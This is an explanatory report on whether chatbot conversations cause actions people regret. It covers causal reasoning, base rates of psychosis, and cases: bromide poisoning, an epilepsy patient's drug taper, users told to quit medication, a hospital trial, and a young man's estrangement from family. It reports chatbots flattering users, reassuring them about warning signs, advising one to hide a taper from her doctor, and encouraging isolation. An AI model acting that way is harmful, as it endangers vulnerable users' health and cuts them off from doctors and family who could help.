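# How chatbot conversations lead to real-world actions that users regret

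## What does it mean to say that a conversation led to an action?

People consult chatbots about symptoms, marriages, debts and grief, as well as homework and computer code. After long conversations with a chatbot, some people have stopped taking medication, broken with relatives, spent their savings or turned violent, and their families, doctors or lawyers have blamed the conversations. This is a causal claim that may be true in some cases and false in others, and showing that the action came after the conversation is not enough to establish it.

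One case shows how hard it can be to say that a conversation led to an action. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who read about the harms of table salt and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After reading in a ChatGPT conversation that bromide could replace chloride, he used sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department and told staff that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His doctors concluded that he had bromide poisoning, and he recovered over a three-week admission.

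The doctors never saw his chat log. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of use, under which the service is not for diagnosis or treatment and users should not rely on it as their only source of facts. The spokesperson added that OpenAI trains its products to prompt people to seek professional advice.

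### From conversation to regret

Between the man's conversation and anything he might later regret lie several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence that would establish it | The bromism case |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The full chat log, with dates and model version | The man's recollection only |
| Belief | What the person thought before and after, from messages, notes or people who knew them | He already distrusted chloride; the bromide idea apparently came from ChatGPT |
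| Decision | When the person made up their mind, and what else they weighed | A "personal experiment", which he linked to having studied nutrition at college |
| Act | Purchases, pharmacy refills, bank transfers, sent messages | Three months of bromide, by his own account |
| Consequence | A medical, financial or legal finding that ties the harm to the act | Blood bromide more than 200 times the top of the normal range |
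| Regret | The person's own later judgement | None on record |

In this case, the evidence is solid only for the later links in the chain from conversation to harm. A laboratory can measure bromide, but because the conversation is lost, nobody can measure what it contributed to the man's plans. The same problem arises in any case where the log is missing, however well doctors or police have documented the harm.

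Real cases do not always pass through every link. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. Some users came to believe in conspiracies that Claude had endorsed, and then acted on that belief. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These users' beliefs need not have changed, because they had let Claude decide what to say. Some users also reported the result of each step and asked for the next instruction, so their actions shaped the conversation as well as resulting partly from it.

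### What would have happened otherwise

A conversation led to an action if the same person would have acted differently had the conversation not happened or gone differently. Epidemiologists call what would have happened the counterfactual. In *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, Höfler (2005) writes Y<sub>t</sub> for a person's outcome with some exposure and Y<sub>c</sub> for the same person's outcome, at the same time, under the comparison condition. The exposure had an effect on that person if Y<sub>t</sub> ≠ Y<sub>c</sub>, but only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so nobody can observe both.

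Höfler acknowledges that physical traces can sometimes establish the cause in a single case, as when a bullet in a body matches a particular gun. The closest equivalent in a chat log is wording that appears verbatim in a message the user later sent. Such a match shows only where the words came from, and the user might have sent a similar message anyway.

Anyone claiming that a conversation caused an action also has to say what they are comparing the conversation with. Without any chatbot, the man with bromism might have searched the web, found a chemistry page that groups bromide with chloride, and run the same experiment. If a chatbot had asked what the salt was for and warned him, he would have been more likely to stop. The comparison with no chatbot helps show whether people are better off having chatbots, while the comparison with a more careful one helps show whether a company built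 this one badly. A conversation might make no difference on one comparison and a large difference on the other, and much of the public argument about these cases switches between the two.

When people say a chatbot should have behaved differently, they are usually thinking of sycophancy or memory. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It comes partly from training, because companies tune their models partly on people's ratings of replies, which can reward agreement over accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with a marked potential to distort their beliefs or choices. Memory, when the user has turned it on, carries details from earlier sessions into later ones. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how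 the two could compound. A chatbot might reassure someone about the same grievance week after week, retain a mistaken assumption, and fit its replies more and more closely to what the user already accepts. At the extreme, this would be a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. Li and colleagues propose this as a mechanism to investigate and report no measured effect of memory.

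### One cause among several

An action that follows a chatbot conversation can have several causes, such as the chatbot, an illness and the family, though disputes over individual cases often look for only one. Rothman and Greenland (2005) illustrate this in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* with a light switch, which seems to be the sole cause of a light going on only because the wiring, the power and the bulb are already in place. In their fuller example, a head injury damages a person's balance, and years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The ice and the old injury both contributed, and perhaps so did the shoes, the wind and the missing handrail. They define a cause of an event as something without which the event would not have happened, or would have happened later, with everything else held fixed.

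A pre-existing illness therefore does not rule out a chatbot as a cause, just as the head injury does not rule out the ice. But proving that a chatbot contributed is not enough to make its maker responsible for the whole outcome. That requires a further legal or moral argument, and the law has its own concept of "proximate" cause for this purpose.

Shares of causation also need not add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland give made-up rates of head and neck cancer, per 100,000 people per year: 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. For people who do both, removing smoking would cut the rate from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Removing alcohol would cut it from 12 to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The shares overlap because some cases needed both. Similarly, a psychiatrist who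 attributes most of a breakdown to sleeplessness and an engineer who attributes most of it to sycophancy could both be right.

### Telling a cause from a companion

*The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of how patients use chatbots, describes a survey of 20,847 American adults in which more frequent AI use was associated with a roughly 30% greater risk of moderate depression. Heavy use may lower people's mood. The link could also reflect reverse causation, in which the crisis leads to the use, if depressed people turn to chatbots because they are awake at night and short of company. Or it could reflect confounding, in which a third factor drives both the chatbot use and the harm. Losing a job, for example, may lower people's mood and also give them more time to use chatbots.

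For the most serious outcomes, the obvious confounder is an emerging mental illness. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, talks a great deal, spends freely and quarrels with relatives. If a chatbot is available, they will do much of that talking to it. The chat log will then be long and strange, and the disaster will follow it, whether or not the chatbot made anything worse. More than one of these explanations can also hold for the same person. Li and colleagues note that when users grow isolated, using the assistant may contribute to their isolation, result from it, or both.

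Rival explanations often predict different patterns, which researchers can check. Rothman and Greenland recount a dispute over why women on oestrogen therapy had more cancer of the womb lining. Sceptics proposed that oestrogen merely caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors, who then found existing tumours. If so, the excess should have been greatest among women who had just started treatment. It was just as large among long-term users, so the theory could explain only a small fraction of cases. With chatbots, researchers can check the order of events in a person's life. If illness came first, changes in sleep, spending and speech should come before the heavy use, and the odd ideas should appear in the user's messages before they appear in the chatbot's.

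Random assignment is the strongest remedy because it doesn't depend on anything about the person. Suppose researchers randomly give half of a large group of volunteers a chatbot that tends to agree and the other half one that tends to challenge. People who have lost a job, have a family history of psychosis, or have some trait nobody thought to ask about will end up in both halves in roughly equal numbers. Höfler calls this exchangeability, meaning that each half shows how the other would have fared with the other chatbot. Any later difference between the halves comes from the chatbots or from chance, and chance matters less in a larger sample. Random assignment also rules out reverse causation, because a crisis can't influence which chatbot someone gets.

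However, a trial of this kind estimates an average effect and cannot show whether a conversation led any one person to act. Researchers also cannot ethically assign people to a chatbot they expect to do serious harm, so they have to rely on other designs to study the worst outcomes.

### Coincidence among a billion users

The base rate of an event is how often it happens in a population with or without chatbots. For a first episode of psychosis there is a usable figure. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled the available studies and arrived at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Suppose those users fall ill at the pooled rate and ChatGPT has no effect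 on anybody's mind. Then:

1,000,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 266,000 first episodes a year, or about 5,100 a week.

The confidence interval gives a range of roughly 4,200 to 6,100 a week. The true uncertainty is wider, because the pooled studies covered adults aged 18 to 64, nearly four in five took place in Europe, and their results varied greatly from place to place. The figure also leaves out relapses among people who were already ill. Still, thousands of current ChatGPT users would have a first psychotic episode every week by coincidence alone.

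Most of them would be light users, whereas the published cases involve heavy use. But if, for illustration, one user in a hundred is a heavy user, coincidence would still produce about 50 cases a week among heavy users. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 review that gathered 26 apparent instances of psychosis in the context of heavy chatbot use. A collection of that size cannot show that chatbots raise the rate of psychosis. Kahlon and colleagues acknowledge that case reports and media accounts cannot establish how common the problem is or what causes it.

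But this arithmetic is not a reason to dismiss the cases. If ChatGPT raised the rate by a tenth, some 27,000 more people a year would be affected, and doctors seeing them one at a time could not tell them apart from other patients. A trial would also have trouble detecting the increase, because even with 10,000 people in each group, there would be only about three first episodes per group in a year.

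Coincidence can explain why an action came soon after a conversation. It explains less well a log in which the chatbot introduces the central false idea or talks a hesitant user out of calling a doctor. Such details are evidence about the individual case, which a count of cases can't provide. However, a person who is already deluded will naturally bring the delusion to the chatbot, so a log full of delusional ideas proves little unless we know the order in which they appeared.

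### The probability of causation

A well-designed study may one day find that heavy users do fall ill more often. Courts and families would then want to know how likely it is that the chatbot played a part in one particular illness. The usual starting point is the relative risk, or RR: the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. From it comes an estimate of the probability of causation:

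(RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose 10 people fall ill in a year in a group of light users, and 15 in an equally large and otherwise similar group of heavy users. The relative risk is 1.5, so the formula gives 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. This means 5 of the 15 cases are in excess of the 10 that would have happened anyway. These numbers are invented because the published evidence on chatbots and psychosis includes no cohort data from which to calculate a relative risk.

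At a relative risk of 2 the formula gives exactly one half, so 2 looks like a natural threshold in civil cases, where a claimant has to show that something is more likely than not. In *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean tobacco ruling, Broadbent (2015) argues that a relative risk below 2 does not defeat a claim, because the formula gives only a lower bound. He accepts that a relative risk above 2 can support a claim if it reflects real causation and the claimant resembles the people studied. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, counts equating the formula's result with the probability of causation among the most common errors that expert witnesses make, and notes that the error has entered precedents and statutes.

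The shortfall arises because an exposure can play a part in an illness that would have come anyway. Höfler separates the cases that would never have happened without the exposure (A<sub>2</sub>) from those that would have happened later (A<sub>1</sub>). If A<sub>T</sub> is the number of all cases among the exposed, the exposure played a part in (A<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>) ÷ A<sub>T</sub> of them, but the formula gives roughly A<sub>2</sub> ÷ A<sub>T</sub>. In the invented example, suppose that 4 of the 10 heavy users who would have fallen ill that year regardless did so some months sooner because of their conversations. The chatbot then contributed to 9 of the 15 cases, or 60%, but the formula still gives a third. This matters for chatbots because a common account of the worst cases is that the conversation triggered a crisis in somebody who was already close to one. To estimate A<sub>1</sub>,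 researchers would need to know how the illness would have developed without the exposure, and they seldom do.

The estimate of one third can be too low if chatbots also prevent some cases. If they prevented 3 of the 10 expected cases and caused 8 new ones, the total would still be 15 and the relative risk 1.5, but chatbots would have caused more than half of the cases that occurred. Confounding can also make the estimate too high. If heavy users were more fragile to begin with, some of the 5 excess cases would have occurred without chatbots.

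### Regret as a yardstick

Whether a conversation changed what someone did is a separate question from whether the change was for the worse. Regret, a person's later judgement that they should not have acted as they did, is an appealing test of the second because it lets the person affected decide. Regret also sometimes appears in the chat log. Sharma and colleagues treated remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" as a sign that a conversation had actually led a user to act against their own values.

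The test is least reliable for the most serious harms. Among the users in that study who adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement and acted on it, some ended relationships or lost money, and most kept the belief and expressed no regret. People who died cannot regret what they did. Others may regret their actions but never tell the chatbot, so researchers reading the logs will miss them. The man's experiment in the bromism report plainly harmed him, but the report does not record whether he regretted it.

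People can also regret sound decisions. Someone who thinks carefully with a chatbot about leaving a failing firm, leaves, and then spends a year out of work may well wish they had stayed, even if the choice was right given what they knew at the time. Relatives may also judge an action differently from the person who took it. A mother whose son has stopped answering her calls may be certain that a chatbot turned him against her, while he considers the break the best thing he ever did. Her account is good evidence of how the break affected her, and perhaps of how and when he changed, but it cannot replace his own judgement of the break.

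Suppose a woman describes her partner's behaviour to a chatbot over several weeks, comes to see it as abuse, works out with the chatbot's help where she could go, and leaves. The conversation changed what she believed, decided and did, and each causal link is as strong as in the worst cases. Her partner might say that a chatbot broke up the household, and she might doubt her decision for months, but if her account was accurate, the chatbot helped her greatly.

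Someone reading the log may not be able to tell whether the chatbot's judgment of a partner was accurate, because the chatbot hears only one side. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude labelled partners "abusive" or "toxic" and told users to leave, and an outside reader would often struggle to tell whether such a conversation came from a woman in danger or from someone whose relationship was going through a bad month. Advising patience is also risky. If a woman in danger followed that advice and stayed, she might come to serious harm, and there would probably be no case report, because she would have taken no action that a doctor or journalist could trace back to the conversation.

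## Have chatbots led people to stop taking their medication?

Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 at 31. She had spent the previous four weeks coming off her epilepsy drug on a schedule that her parents allege ChatGPT drew up. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October 2026, and no court has ruled on their claims. Hers is probably the best-documented case of someone stopping medication after talking to a chatbot, because reporters have read her complete chat log.

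### Bowen Wan

*27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes Wan, who had had epilepsy since she was 14. The drug that once controlled it stopped working, she sometimes had several seizures in a day, and she went on sick leave in 2021. Her doctors at one point discussed brain surgery. Lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, had reduced her seizures to a few a month. She started using ChatGPT in 2023 for questions about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. By 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week, considered it a friend, and phoned her parents less often than before.

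According to *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026), an account in the Chinese magazine 新周刊, she wanted to take less lamotrigine because she believed it was affecting her speech, and she wanted to be fluent in job interviews. Amazon had told her on her 31st birthday, in November 2025, that it was cutting her job. A month earlier, after waiting three and a half years, she had become eligible to file for permanent residence, which required an American employer. Her permission to work was due to run out in mid-February.

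The complaint, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), describes a plan to taper Wan's lamotrigine from 400 milligrams a day to zero over about 25 days, starting on 16 January. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that the parents also allege ChatGPT later sped up the taper. ChatGPT allegedly advised Wan not to mention the taper at a doctor's appointment on 29 January. It also allegedly praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level.

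Within days of starting to cut down, Wan described confusion, gaps in time and episodes that resembled her old seizures. ChatGPT attributed them to her brain readjusting. The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) counted at least 158 occasions, in more than 270,000 messages, on which she raised a concern about the process. The chatbot sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly it reassured her. After reaching zero, she asked whether she should start taking the drug again or slow down, and it told her to stay at zero the next day.

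Her last message, on 11 February, was about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT replied that it was not dangerous. She died on or about 12 February. Acquaintances found her on the 14th after her parents asked them to check on her. The county medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, below the laboratory range of 3 to 14.

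OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". Its spokesman said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, that was no longer available, and the company said newer models are better at recognising when a situation needs urgent attention. These statements do not establish whether GPT-4o contributed to her death.

### What documents could prove

The chat log can show what ChatGPT wrote and when. Most importantly, it may show whether Wan or ChatGPT first proposed stopping altogether. By her parents' account, Wan asked for help lowering her dose, and the chatbot produced schedules that ended at zero. Someone who wants clearer speech might well settle for a somewhat smaller dose. If ChatGPT proposed stopping first, the conversation changed her plan. If Wan asked for it, ChatGPT worked out the details of a decision she had already made, which might still have affected what she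 did.

The log also covers the months before the January plan. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* dates the first conversations about changing medication to May 2025, when Wan was worried that an antidepressant was affecting her thinking. ChatGPT compared drugs and doses for her and helped her write to her doctor, the epilepsy specialist Nicholas Poolos, who agreed to a change but thought the dose she wanted was too low to work. When she said that she distrusted her doctors, the chatbot suggested that their advice came from aversion to risk. It also used the phrase "self-initiated dosage adjustment", which medical professionals told the Times they had never heard. Wan was therefore going around her doctors, with ChatGPT's help, well before the taper. A careful reader of the log could probably work out whether ChatGPT started that pattern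 or joined one already under way.

She almost certainly took much less of the drug. Its level in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest value in the laboratory's range. Drug levels can change after death, and a low level alone could reflect doses missed for any reason, but this one is consistent with dated messages about a taper that was due to reach zero around 10 February. Pharmacy records and a count of the remaining tablets could narrow down the dates.

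Clinic notes could confirm what happened on 29 January. The alleged advice to keep quiet came before the appointment, so it could have caused her silence. The alleged praise came after she had decided against the blood test, so it can't have caused that decision, though it may have helped her stick to it. The concealment may matter most of everything her parents allege, because Poolos was the person most likely to have stopped the taper. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that he told the Times it would have been malpractice for him to take away a drug that was clearly working.

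### Did stopping the drug kill her?

The recorded cause of death does not settle this. Doctors use the term SUDEP when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and a post-mortem examination finds no other explanation, and it sometimes happens to people who take every dose. Harden and colleagues (2017), in the American Academy of Neurology's SUDEP guideline, put the rate at about 1.2 deaths per 1,000 adults with epilepsy per year. People who have three or more convulsive seizures a year have about 15 times the risk of those who have none, and their rate may be as high as 18 per 1,000.

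Wan died 27 days after the alleged start of the taper. For an average adult with epilepsy, the chance of SUDEP in a period of that length is

1.2 ÷ 1,000 × 27 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000.

At the higher rate, the chance is about 1 in 750. With epilepsy as severe as hers, she might have been closer to that figure even on her full dose. Both chances are small, but neither is the probability that her death was a coincidence, because nobody knows how many people with epilepsy have cut their doses with a chatbot's help. If tens of thousands have, a few would have died within the month anyway.

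The medical case for a link depends more on mechanism than on timing. Uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). The American label for lamotrigine warns that stopping it abruptly may make seizures more frequent, and Wan described what sounded like seizures as her dose fell. Under the formula for the probability of causation, if the taper more than doubled her risk over those weeks, it more likely than not contributed to her death. An increase that large seems quite plausible, given how steeply the risk rises with seizures. The result would still be an estimate for people like her, since a post-mortem cannot show that she would have lived through February on 400 milligrams.

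Lamotrigine's label recommends that doctors withdraw the drug in stages over at least two weeks, so a 25-day taper was not unusually fast, at least before the alleged acceleration. The greater danger was probably that the taper ended with Wan off the drug that worked. A doctor who withdraws an epilepsy drug normally has a reason to think the patient can do without it, or has another drug ready, and watches for seizures in case the withdrawal needs to be reversed. When Wan's warning signs came, ChatGPT allegedly explained them as part of her recovery. This reassurance is at least as important to the causal claim as the schedule.

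### Would she have stopped anyway?

There is a good case that she would have stopped her medication without ChatGPT. She had a strong motive and a deadline, she distrusted her doctors, and instructions for reducing a drug are easy to find online. 新周刊 also reports that she stopped medication twice after her diagnosis. If either occasion was before she started using ChatGPT in 2023, she had already stopped a drug without a chatbot's encouragement, and OpenAI would have a good defence. If both were later, they would support that defence much less.

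The 158 expressions of concern are the best evidence on the other side. A person determined to stop doesn't usually ask repeatedly whether it is safe, or ask at the end whether she should start again. Wan appears to have hesitated for weeks. Without a chatbot, she might have taken at least some of those worries to her parents, a pharmacist or the clinic, and most people she could have asked would have told her to call her doctor. Returning seizures may also have clouded her judgement as the weeks went on, which would have made her more dependent on the chatbot.

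It is easier to estimate what Wan would have done with a more careful chatbot than with no chatbot. Each of the 158 messages was a chance for a different reply, and a single one might have changed what she did. Critics have long described GPT-4o as too agreeable, and the reassurance looks like sycophancy, although it is hard to tell from a few published replies whether the model was agreeing with Wan or just mistaken about epilepsy. Her parents point out that OpenAI's rules for its models treat reproducing copyrighted text as a firm limit, while the restriction on medical advice is only a default that a user can override in conversation. They are suing for, among other things, negligence through the unlicensed practice of medicine, failure to warn and wrongful death. Even if a court accepted that a safer reply would probably have saved her, it would still have to decide whether OpenAI had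 a legal duty to provide one.

The public quotations from the log come from her parents' lawyers, who chose them to support a claim, and from reporters, who chose them to tell a story. The count of 158 also depends on what the Times treated as a concern. Neither point undermines the main outline, but the 270,000 messages could contain much that points the other way, including the times ChatGPT did send her to her doctors.

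### Other people who stopped

The case of Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, is the closest parallel in which the person survived. Kashmir Hill reported it in the Times in June 2025, in *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling*. Torres had been asking ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a simulation. When he mentioned that he took sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, ChatGPT told him to give them up, and he did. He gave the newspaper his transcripts, more than 2,000 pages from about a week, so it is unusually clear that the instruction came before the act. A psychologist who looked at some of the transcripts called them dangerous. Torres and his mother said that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. But the transcripts can't show how far he had already drifted when he asked, and a person who is entering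 a delusional spiral may drop his medication for reasons of his own. When Torres later accused ChatGPT of lying, it said that it had manipulated him. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot that agrees too readily with its user will also agree with an accusation. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to reduce the ways in which ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

The evidence is much weaker for a case that Futurism, a technology news site, published the same month in *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds*. A woman said that her sister, who had managed schizophrenia with medication for years, began calling ChatGPT her best friend, said it had confirmed she did not have schizophrenia, and stopped taking her medication. According to the woman, her sister also used ChatGPT to confirm side effects she had not been having. Nothing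 in the article indicates that anyone but the sister read the chat log, so what ChatGPT wrote is known only through the woman and her sister, who was ill. OpenAI replied that it had built in safeguards to reduce the chance of ChatGPT reinforcing harmful ideas.

It is hard to tell whether ChatGPT caused the patient in that case to stop her medication, because people with schizophrenia often stop anyway. In a large American trial that Lieberman and colleagues published in 2005, 74% of patients with chronic schizophrenia stopped their assigned drug within 18 months, although many moved to another one. Doubting the diagnosis is also a common feature of the illness. A relapse might begin with the patient deciding she is well and then looking for someone to agree with her, in which case the relapse would have led to the conversation with ChatGPT, not the reverse. This explanation would be less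 convincing if the chat log showed her defending her diagnosis and ChatGPT arguing her out of it.

Psychiatrists had the chat log in at least one published case where a patient stopped her medication, though nobody in the report claims that a chatbot advised her to. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her messages showed the chatbot encouraging the belief. She recovered in hospital on an antipsychotic, but then stopped taking it, restarted a prescription stimulant and kept using chatbots heavily. Three months after recovering, she relapsed and was readmitted. Any or all of these changes and habits could have contributed. A doctor who read only the chat log might have blamed the chatbot, although stopping the antipsychotic would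 explain the relapse just as well.

The evidence also varies in related cases, where people took something harmful on a chatbot's advice. In the bromide poisoning case, the doctors never had the chat log, so the account of ChatGPT's part relies on the patient's memory. The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose in 2025, appears to have his conversations. Their complaint quotes them at length; Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) dates it to 12 May 2026. The family alleges that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous mixture of substances on the day he died. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, they also allege that it did so unprompted and without warning that the mixture would probably be fatal. If the log confirms this, it would be strong evidence about that particular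 mixture, but weaker evidence about whether he would have been taking drugs at all without ChatGPT. OpenAI has called the death heartbreaking and has said that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, and to encourage people to seek help. No court has decided the case.

### A randomised test in a Chinese hospital

All of these people came to public attention because something went wrong. Measuring how chatbots affect medication use in general requires randomly assigning who gets to use one. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did this at a large public hospital in Sichuan province between 2 June and 3 July 2025. The experiment mainly measured what doctors prescribed, so its results are more relevant to starting medication than to stopping it.

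The hospital's patients book specialists directly, without going through a family doctor, and a typical consultation lasts nine minutes. The patients' average age was 45 and 44% were farmers, so few were likely to be using AI already. The researchers first assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to a group whose patients might get the chatbot. The other 62 saw only patients without it. Each of the 12,498 online bookings with the first group then had an even chance of including a link to the chatbot, which a start-up had built on a general-purpose language model. Patients had about a day before the appointment to describe their symptoms and ask questions. The screen displayed a reminder throughout that the chatbot did not replace a doctor.

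Excluding no-shows left 11,666 visits to compare, 5,828 of them with the link. Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of those 5,828 visits (17%). Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors used it more.

The main estimate compares patients of the same doctor:

Y<sub>i</sub> = α + β·Treated<sub>i</sub> + γX<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>p(i)</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here Y<sub>i</sub> is an outcome of visit i, such as whether it ended in a prescription. Treated<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the patient got the link and 0 otherwise, X<sub>i</sub> covers age, sex, occupation and whether it was a first visit, δ<sub>p(i)</sub> accounts for the doctor's habits, and ε<sub>i</sub> is everything else. β is the effect of being offered the chatbot, whether or not the patient opened it. To estimate the effect of using it, the researchers essentially divide β by the share of those patients who used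 it. For prescriptions, that gives 4.6 ÷ 0.171, or about 27 percentage points. This is valid if the link had no effect on patients who ignored it, which seems reasonable, and the result applies only to patients who would use the chatbot if offered it.

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of the offer (percentage points) | Estimated effect of use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
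| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

For comparison, 87% of all these visits ended in a prescription and 23% included a test. Opioid prescriptions also fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. Spending on drugs fell and spending on tests seemed to rise, so total spending stayed about the same. The results for overall prescriptions and testing are the most robust. They hold when Chen and colleagues account for similarities among patients of the same doctor, and when they count only each patient's first visit. The fall in return visits doesn't hold in either check, and the fall in antibiotics disappears in the second.

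The conversations may explain why doctors prescribed less. Patients mentioned medication in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot mentioned it in 59% of its replies. It added a caution to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 88% for antibiotics and 91% for traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients seem to have brought this attitude to their appointments. The effects were larger with doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, and with doctors who had prescribed more heavily before the experiment. Doctors did not change how they treated patients who did not have the chatbot, and the difference between the two groups of doctors disappeared after the experiment ended.

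The researchers then sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. When the models mentioned tests, they recommended them without caution 92% to 99% of the time. They recommended medication without caution much less often, and the rate varied from 10% to 56% depending on the model. The hospital's chatbot was closest to GPT-5.5. GPT-4o, the model Wan used, recommended medication without caution more than half the time, partly because the researchers counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations.

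Chen and colleagues argue that the models' answers would not differ so much if they reflected only the medical evidence, so the level of caution must reflect choices by the companies. That seems right. They also link these choices to legal liability, since a company can be blamed for a bad drug recommendation but hardly for suggesting a blood test that somebody else pays for. This is plausible but harder to establish, because a company that cared only about patients might also warn more about drugs than about tests.

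The experiment assigned the link at random, so it shows that a short conversation can change what happens with medication. But it doesn't show that chatbots lead people to stop drugs they already take. The study wasn't designed to have anyone go against a doctor, and the conversations were brief. The records showed no clear change in whether patients bought the medicines their doctors prescribed. In the surveys, patients offered the chatbot said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, but only 13% of patients answered, with fewer answers from those who got the link. General wariness about drugs may also help some people and harm others. A warning about side effects is probably useful to someone about to take an unnecessary antibiotic, but it could lead someone else to quit a drug that controls their seizures or psychosis.

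Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the patients were better off with fewer prescriptions. Overprescribing is well documented in China, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for drugs the patient needed. The extra tests may have caught illnesses early or simply cost money, and the hospital's records don't show which. The apparent fall in return visits could mean that patients recovered sooner, or that they felt less need to come back after talking to the chatbot. To settle these questions, clinicians would have to judge each visit without knowing which patients had the chatbot, and researchers would need a record of how the patients' health turned out.

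## Have chatbots led people to cut off family or end relationships?

Bowen Wan phoned her parents less often once she considered ChatGPT a friend, but their lawsuit is mainly about her medication. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to stop speaking to them. Shamblin, 23, had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died by suicide on 25 July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Los Angeles that November (McGuireWoods, 2025). Their case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California state court, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents them.

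When the family sued, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people toward real-world support.

### Zane Shamblin's silence

The *Amended Complaint* (2026) filed by the family's lawyers, The Lanier Law Firm, quotes Shamblin's chat log at length. On 31 May 2025 he told ChatGPT that his mother had rung about openings at his uncle's company. He had not been applying for jobs and did not want his family to find out. Before answering the call, he had panicked and mentally listed things he might have done wrong. ChatGPT attributed the panic to "the pattern that settled in over time", and wrote of judgement and eggshells. The lawyers say that nothing he had previously written to ChatGPT suggested trouble with his parents. If so, ChatGPT introduced the idea that they had caused his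 panic.

He stopped answering their calls on 4 June. The lawyers quote or describe these later exchanges:

| Date | What Shamblin told ChatGPT | From the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | It was his mother's birthday, and he felt guilty for not texting her | He didn't owe anyone his presence because of a birthday, and should reach out when he decided to |
| 17 June | Police had come to check on him, and he had spoken to his parents | The check was "violating", and what happened next was up to him |
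| 21 June | His father had rung again and he had let it ring | This was a "power move" |
| 4 July | He was ignoring messages from his siblings and grandmother | An offer to help him write them one short message, but also a description of his isolation as a "lifeboat" |

His parents had asked the police to visit him because his phone had not moved for days. They never heard his voice again after that day's call.

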